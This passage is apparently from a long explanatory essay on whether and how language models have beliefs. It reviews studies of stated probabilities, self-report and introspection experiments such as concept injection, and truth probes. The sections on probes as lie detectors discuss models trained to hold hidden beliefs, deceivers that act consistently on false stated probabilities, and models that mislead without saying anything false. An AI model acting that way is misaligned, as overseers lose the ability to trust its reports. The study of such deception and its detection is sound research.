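The models also differ. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller models, all now well behind the best current ones, and Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models have the most trouble with bets. But capability probably doesn't fully explain the results, because Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy did not predict its consistency well, and better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent. The obvious next step is to repeat the Metaculus test with current models, letting them reason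 first and varying the market price.

Until then, the interpreter can treat a strong model's stated probability as a good guide to its decisions when the terms are simple and explicit. She should be more careful when the prompt contains another probability, such as a market price, that the model has to weigh against its own.

### A shared belief or a shared input?

A model's outputs may agree only because they all respond to the same description. Given a description of an elderly patient with diabetes, the model will state a high probability and recommend screening, but perhaps neither output depends on a belief. The model might have learned one rule for stating probabilities about such patients and another for giving advice about them.

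For capable models, a single latent number per patient predicted both the stated probabilities and the decisions well, and adding a second number did not improve the predictions. This counts against the view that the models use separate rules for the two outputs. Suppose that being over 70 and having diabetes each raise a model's stated probability of kidney disease from 10% to 20%. If the model's decisions depend on the same belief, the two facts should also have the same effect on its willingness to screen, because each changes the belief by the same amount. Under separate rules, age might matter more for the probability and diabetes more for the decision. One number would then predict the outputs poorly, and a second would help.

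The branching experiment also helps, because it holds the patient fixed. Differences in reasoning about a single patient carried over from the model's reports to its decisions. But the answers that followed one piece of reasoning all shared that text, so the experiment can't show whether the text put the model into one state that guided every answer or the model worked out each answer from the text afresh. An interpretationist may not care, since the predictions are the same either way, but a representationalist will want to look inside the model to find out.

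A more serious worry is that the 16 questions are too alike. Twelve of them state a threshold, costs or odds, and all of them ask for reasoning first. A capable model can write "the risk is about 15%" each time and then apply the rule in the prompt. The estimate would still guide the choice, but only in response to wording that almost instructs the model to use a probability. The plain decisions, such as whether to screen the patient, are better evidence, but each domain has only one.

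### Beyond single decisions

In each of these experiments, the model makes one decision about a problem with two possible outcomes. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that such problems are a very limited part of what people use language models for, and say future work should go beyond them. Wilder also calls for more complicated settings that put the models under more stress in the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs?*.

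The choices in these studies are also written answers, just like the stated probabilities. A model that answers "Accept the bet" wins and loses nothing, and no patient gets a test because of its advice. Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A model that acts in the world might therefore behave differently.

Early evidence from longer tasks is mixed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks agents' preferred actions as they reasoned, along with six reports of what they took the current situation to be. Agents changed their preferred action 682 times, but at least one report switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 cases where an agent switched from the best action to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct.

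The six reports covered only the current situation, so this result may not reflect a wide gap between belief and action. A chess player can change her mind about a move because she has changed her view of what it will lead to, while still believing the same things about where the pieces are. Adding the reports also improved forecasts of when an agent would abandon the best action, raising a standard accuracy score from 0.273 to 0.334.

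*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) examines language models playing a board game with hidden information. It reports that the models stated their beliefs fluently but with poor calibration, and that there was a gap between their beliefs and their actions. The rate of illegal moves rose from 1.2% to 20.0% as games went on. Poor calibration alone doesn't show that a model's choices fail to match its stated probabilities, since a player can act on a mistaken belief. The illegal moves suggest that the models lost track of the game, which is a different problem. A probability that a model states early in a long task may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later, so the interpreter should ask for the probability again close to the action she wants to explain.

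### Whether prediction is enough

Suppose a simple hospital program calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from her age, weight and medical history, prints the figure, and recommends screening when it is above 20%. That one number would predict everything the program does and is sensibly related to each output, but few people would say that the program believes the patient is ill.

The program arguably meets Wilder's normative standard, since within its narrow task it acts as a rational agent with that estimate would. But it can't do anything outside that task, such as judge a game of Werewolf or accept a bet on terms that nobody programmed. For capable models, the predictions that carried over to new framings and domains are therefore better evidence of belief than the high concordance within one domain. Those predictions still cover only three domains and one style of question.

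Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models will do. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief, and that models may form beliefs very differently from people.

Part of the resistance is to the word "belief" itself. In her satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman imagines a speaker whose audience objects to "beliefs", then to "subjective distributions", and eventually to every replacement. One reader replied that the word implies consciousness and encourages people to treat a machine as a person. Hullman answered that "belief distribution" is the conventional name in decision theory for the probabilities an agent gives in a decision problem, and that she is sceptical of claims that language models have human-like feelings. Interpreters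 can avoid the misunderstanding by saying which sense they mean. The experiments concern beliefs in the decision-theoretic sense and don't address consciousness.

Yamin and colleagues describe passing the tests as closer to failing to refute a model's stated belief than to proving it. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could state a probability it doesn't believe and then make every decision that someone who did believe it would make. To detect this, an interpreter would need a choice that the model didn't recognise as part of the test, or evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

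## Self-reports and internal representations as further evidence

An interpreter can check what a model's statements and choices suggest about its beliefs by asking it what it believes or by examining its internal activity. A self-report is itself one of the model's answers, so it can mislead her just as the others can. Examining internal activity avoids that problem, but she then has to work out which pattern of activity, if any, is a belief.

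### Answering "p" and answering "I believe that p"

"Okapis chew the cud" is a claim about okapis, while "I believe that okapis chew the cud" is a claim about the speaker. Either can be true when the other is false, so a model can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a model may tell one user that okapis chew the cud, then tell another, who asks whether it believes this, that it is an AI and has no beliefs. (Saying both in one breath would be an instance of Moore's paradox.)

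The self-report may not add anything. If you ask someone whether she believes the chemist's is open, she will probably think about its opening hours, not about her own mind. Similarly, a model may answer "Do you believe that p?" by answering "Is it true that p?" In that case, "I believe that p" is another paraphrase of p, and the interpreter shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

A model's self-report can add evidence if it covers something the plain answer leaves out, such as how confident the model is or whether it is playing a role. But the report has to depend on the state it describes. A model trained to say that it has no beliefs will say so whatever its internal states are.

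Philosophers say that we have privileged access to our own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while others have to infer it from your face or from what you say. Accurate self-reports don't prove that a model has such access. The same paper describes models that inferred the temperature setting used to generate their text, but they relied on clues that anyone could read, since a different model could infer the setting equally well from the same prompt and text.

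### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing how well two models could predict the behaviour of one of them. They asked Llama 3.1 70B what it would do, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about properties of the reply because a model could reproduce the reply itself by answering the prompt.

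At first, models predicted their own behaviour no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

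In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour shifted to match. However, models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

If a model can predict that it would say yes to "Do okapis chew the cud?", it has some knowledge of its disposition to assent, and an interpreter can use the prediction as evidence of that disposition. Kripke's strengthened principle ties this disposition to belief. But the model may not know whether its assent would be sincere.

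Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. A woman may likewise predict her identical twin's taste in films better than a stranger can because the twins are alike, without any access to her twin's mind. A fairer test compares a model with very similar models, including ones that differ only in the random numbers they started training with.

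They ran this test on 21 open models, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The keepers feed the okapi" and "The keepers feeds the okapi". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

- **Directly**, by the difference between the log probabilities the model gives to the two sentences as text.
- **By asking**, for instance, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

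If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. In the first experiment, a model's answers matched another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, but they matched its own no better than those of a very similar model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

The two measures also agreed poorly within a single model, though both usually picked the grammatical sentence. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If each measure is right 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.25 means they agree on 76% of pairs, compared with 68% by chance.

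Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict their own behavior, so both results could be right. Models may be able to learn a little self-knowledge that they don't have by default. Most of the models people talk to haven't had the kind of training Binder and colleagues used.

### Planting a concept

Self-reports are easier to check if researchers control the state that the model has to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments at Anthropic in which he did this by "concept injection":

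1. He recorded a model's internal activity after the prompt "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remainder is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents dust.
2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its processing, and asked whether it detected one.
3. As the model answered, he added the dust vector to its activity.

To succeed, the model had to name the right concept, and it had to report noticing a thought before it used the word for that concept. Otherwise it could have started talking about dust and worked out the answer from its own text.

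Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the nine production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The same vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result. But Lindsey verified only the detection and the name of the concept. When the model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it may have been making that up.

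In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected a vector for "bread" into the model's activations before that word, the model accepted it as intended. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how odd the text looked. A model's claim that it misspoke about okapis could thus be some evidence of a slip, though even the models that did best in this experiment were unreliable.

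Two papers from 2026 applied the method to open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts and separates detecting an injection from naming the concept. The model detected 242 of the concepts at least 32% of the time. A regression on the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in detection rates, so detection depends heavily on which concept the researchers inject.

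Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, even while its internal activity showed that it had detected one. They used a "logit lens", which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into the words it would favour if processing stopped there, and found clear signs of detection at intermediate layers that faded in the last ones. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate of detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, with its answers carrying 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits.

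### When a self-report contradicts the answers

These results suggest that an interpreter should give positive self-reports more weight than negative ones. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of trials, the model reports 20% of the injections, and its false alarm rate is 3%, about the highest rate compatible with no false alarms in 100 trials. If the model reports an injection, the probability that there was one rises from 50% to 87%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 45%. Denials are therefore weak evidence, and the Qwen results show that changing the prompt can reverse many of them.

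The implications for beliefs are less clear, because injecting "dust" activates a concept but doesn't make the model believe anything about dust. None of these experiments planted a belief that okapis chew the cud and checked whether the model could report it.

When a model's self-report contradicts its other answers, the other answers should usually count for more. If a model affirms that okapis chew the cud in 47 of 50 conversations, draws the conclusions that follow, and gives feeding advice consistent with them, it probably believes this, even if it says it doesn't. The self-report "I have no beliefs" should count for even less, because the model probably learned it as a general statement about AI.

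The interpreter should take a conflicting self-report more seriously when it explains the model's answers in a way she can check. If the model says that it denied the claim only because the user asked it to write as a character, she can remove that instruction and ask again. The MASK study used follow-up questions in a similar way, and the answers usually matched the benchmark's own classification. The explanation persuades her because it predicts the model's behaviour, so she doesn't have to assume that the model has special authority about itself.

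### What a probe measures

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that takes only the activations from one point in the model, not the text, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare using a probe to scanning someone's brain while she considers a claim and trying to infer from the scan alone whether she believes it.

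The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. We can picture the activations for a statement as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The weights define one direction in that space, and the total measures how far along it the point lies.

Researchers often train probes on statements they labelled true or false. The probe learns to predict the labels, which differ from the model's beliefs whenever the model is mistaken. If a model falsely believes that okapis lay eggs, training penalises a probe that correctly detects this belief.

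### Finding a direction by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels altogether. They reasoned that whatever a model's representation of truth looks like, a statement and its negation should get opposite values. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
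2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Train a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise this loss, averaged over many questions:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

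| p⁺ and p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show why the probe's output isn't a credence. A model that was 60% sure of a statement would be coherent, but the loss still pushes the probe towards 0.99. At best, CCS shows whether the model considers the statement more likely true or false.

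CCS, a probe trained without labels, was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could recover what a model knew even when the prompt led it to say something else.

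### Why consistency isn't enough

Many properties other than belief are consistent across negation. One is being true according to the user. If the user has a definite opinion on every question, exactly one of "okapis chew the cud" and "okapis do not chew the cud" has that property, so a probe that tracked the user's opinions would get an excellent score for consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein give other examples, including "true and easily verifiable" and "believed by most Westerners".

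A probe can even reach zero loss without tracking anyone's opinion, by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Step 2 of CCS should prevent this, but it didn't always do so when Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30B for *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. The worst possible score is 50%, because CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true" and researchers use whichever choice scores better. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains more generally that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

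### Probes that fail on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The training statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". On scientific facts outside the training set, the probes were right about 82% of the time. On negated versions of those facts, their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Training on other negated sentences raised it only to 53–60%.

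Lennart Bürger and co-authors later proposed an explanation, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* summarises. They found two directions related to truth. One separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated). The made-up values in the table show how this can mislead a probe.

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
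|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The two directions always agree on affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those does not favor the general direction over the one that reverses under negation. A probe that adds the two together will be at chance on negated statements, and one that relies mostly on the reversing direction will do worse than chance. The classifier in *Truth is Universal*, which takes this into account, distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The failure on negation was therefore a fault of particular probes and does not prove that models have no representation of truth. The probes' high scores on affirmative statements could not have revealed this fault.

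### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. A direction that separates statements about animals from statements about cities would fail, because it doesn't indicate which statements are true. The condition applies only to settled questions, so it can't test whether a probe correctly reads a model's opinion on free will. Researchers considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet.

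*Coherence* requires consistency across negations, rewordings and logical combinations. The probes that failed on "not" are the clearest example of incoherence. Another would be a representation that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" separately but not for the two joined by "and".

*Uniformity* requires the same representation to work across subjects. A representation that worked for the relative sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' convenience, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for us to read.

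*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its answers. Suppose researchers find a representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry", shift it towards falsehood, and ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model uses the representation, its advice should get worse, and it might recommend the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation fails this test. Marks and Tegmark's experiments shifting activations in Llama models are evidence of use, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on this condition unclear.

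The conditions work best together, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe, rather than what the model believes, would probably meet the first three. A probe is also more likely to meet the conditions if the model has a single view of the world. If a model has one fragment in which okapis chew the cud and another in which they don't, a probe that read both fragments perfectly would seem incoherent. An interpreter should therefore check whether the probe's readings vary by topic before concluding that it has failed.

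### Probes as lie detectors

A probe that read a model's beliefs could reveal when the model is lying. To test such a detector, researchers need models that say one thing and are known to believe another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. It also used prompts to make 31 open models lie, ranging in size from 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

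All four of Cooney's detectors tended to work better on prompted lies in more capable models. But on the 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, the detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. The judge's result is partly circular, since Cooney had also used the reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

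Role-play causes similar problems for probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models answering as characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona prompt. One likely reason is that a probe can sometimes do well by detecting prompts that lead to falsehoods, which doesn't help when every answer has the same prompt.

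When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, it isn't obvious that a probe is always wrong to mark the character's claims as true. The probe should mark them as false if the believer is the model, but if the believer is the persona, marking them as true may be correct. An interpreter should therefore decide whose beliefs she wants to measure before she judges the probe.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, though they may still believe what they say, as with the witness's report of the blue Lincoln.

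### Asking many probes at once

If one probe is unreliable, the interpreter can see whether several agree. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose training probes on different layers and applying them to several rewordings of several related claims. They would then measure how far all the results, q, are from the nearest coherent set of probabilities, p:

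L*(q) = min over coherent p of Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how different two probabilities are. If ℓ is twice the squared difference and we consider only one statement and its negation, this expression reduces to the first term of the CCS loss.

Suppose three probes give "okapis chew the cud" the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The nearest single probability is 0.7, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.24. If the probes give 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, the nearest is 0.50, and the squared differences add up to only 0.005. The first set of values is inconsistent, while the second consistently indicates that the model may be unsure. Neither the model's yes-or-no answers nor a single probe could show this difference.

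Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs, if it has any, come from rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If the incoherence is near zero, we might say that the model has beliefs about the claims. If the incoherence is high, the model may have no beliefs about them, or the probes may have found the wrong signals.

Their method still can't guarantee that the probes are detecting beliefs. If training rewards the probes for agreeing, their agreement on the training statements shows little, so the interpreter should measure it on new ones. Adding more related claims rules out more alternatives, such as a probe that only detects the word "not". But it can't rule out another complete and consistent view of the world, such as the user's or a fictional character's, since that also obeys the laws of probability.

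### Why probes need behaviour

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that better probes won't solve the problem on their own. Their main example in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is the difference between belief and *acceptance*, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A vet may think that an okapi probably isn't infectious, but accept that it is until the test results arrive and keep it away from other animals.

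Acceptances guide behaviour, may cover many subjects and must be fairly consistent with each other, so a representation of what a model accepts could meet much the same conditions as a representation of what it believes. We can tell them apart by changing the situation, since beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. The vet, by contrast, might stop accepting that the okapi is infectious if isolation began to harm the animal. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to reveal this difference, and they raise the same doubt about fragmented beliefs.

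Friedman and Duede compare the problem to research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. A set of short true and false sentences may likewise be a poor sample of the conditions in which a model uses its beliefs. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools available and the training, and observing what the model does in each case.

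The argument is strong against testing a probe on one list of sentences but weaker against probing in general, because researchers can also run a probe while they vary the stakes or the topic. If they tell a model to assume that okapis don't chew the cud, and the model's advice changes while the probe's reading stays the same, the probe has helped to separate belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede themselves accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing.

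In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein gave reasons for looking inside models first, writing that models don't plan far ahead, can't receive the winnings of a bet and do little except produce text. The first and last reasons are weaker now that models use search engines and other software, and researchers can fit a latent belief to models' choices.

### When a probe and an assertion disagree

Suppose that a model says okapis don't chew the cud, and a probe gives "okapis chew the cud" 0.95. It is tempting to conclude that the model is lying. How likely this is depends on how often the model lies in such situations. Imagine a probe that reads beliefs correctly 94% of the time, whether or not the model is lying:

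- If the model lies in 2% of cases, probe and assertion will disagree in about 7.8% of cases, and only about a quarter of these will be lies.
- If the model is under pressure and lies in 40% of cases, they will disagree in about 41%, and about nine in ten of these will be lies.

In an ordinary conversation, then, the probe is more likely to be wrong than the model is to be insincere. The interpreter should first check whether the probe works on similar statements under the same conditions. For example, she can test it on claims about giraffes and cows that the model affirms or denies, using the same system prompt and persona. If it fails on those, she should ignore its reading for okapis.

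If the probe passes, she can remove any reason the model had to mislead, such as a user's remark that he will be upset if okapis chew the cud. If the model then stops denying that they do but the probe's reading stays the same, the best explanation is that the denial was insincere. If the reading also changes, that suggests the remark had persuaded the model.

Third, the model may have no single belief. The probe might read high when the conversation is about the okapi's relatives and low when it is about digestion, or probes at different layers might give conflicting readings throughout. Then neither the probe's reading nor the assertion is the model's real opinion. She should attribute two belief fragments if each reading comes with its own consequences, and no belief if the readings follow no pattern.

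She can settle some of these cases by checking which reading better predicts the model's other answers. If the model denies that okapis chew the cud but advises a keeper not to worry about an okapi that keeps chewing after its meal, the advice fits the probe result better than it fits the denial. If the advice follows the denial, whatever the probe has found isn't guiding the model, and she has no reason to prefer it to the denial.
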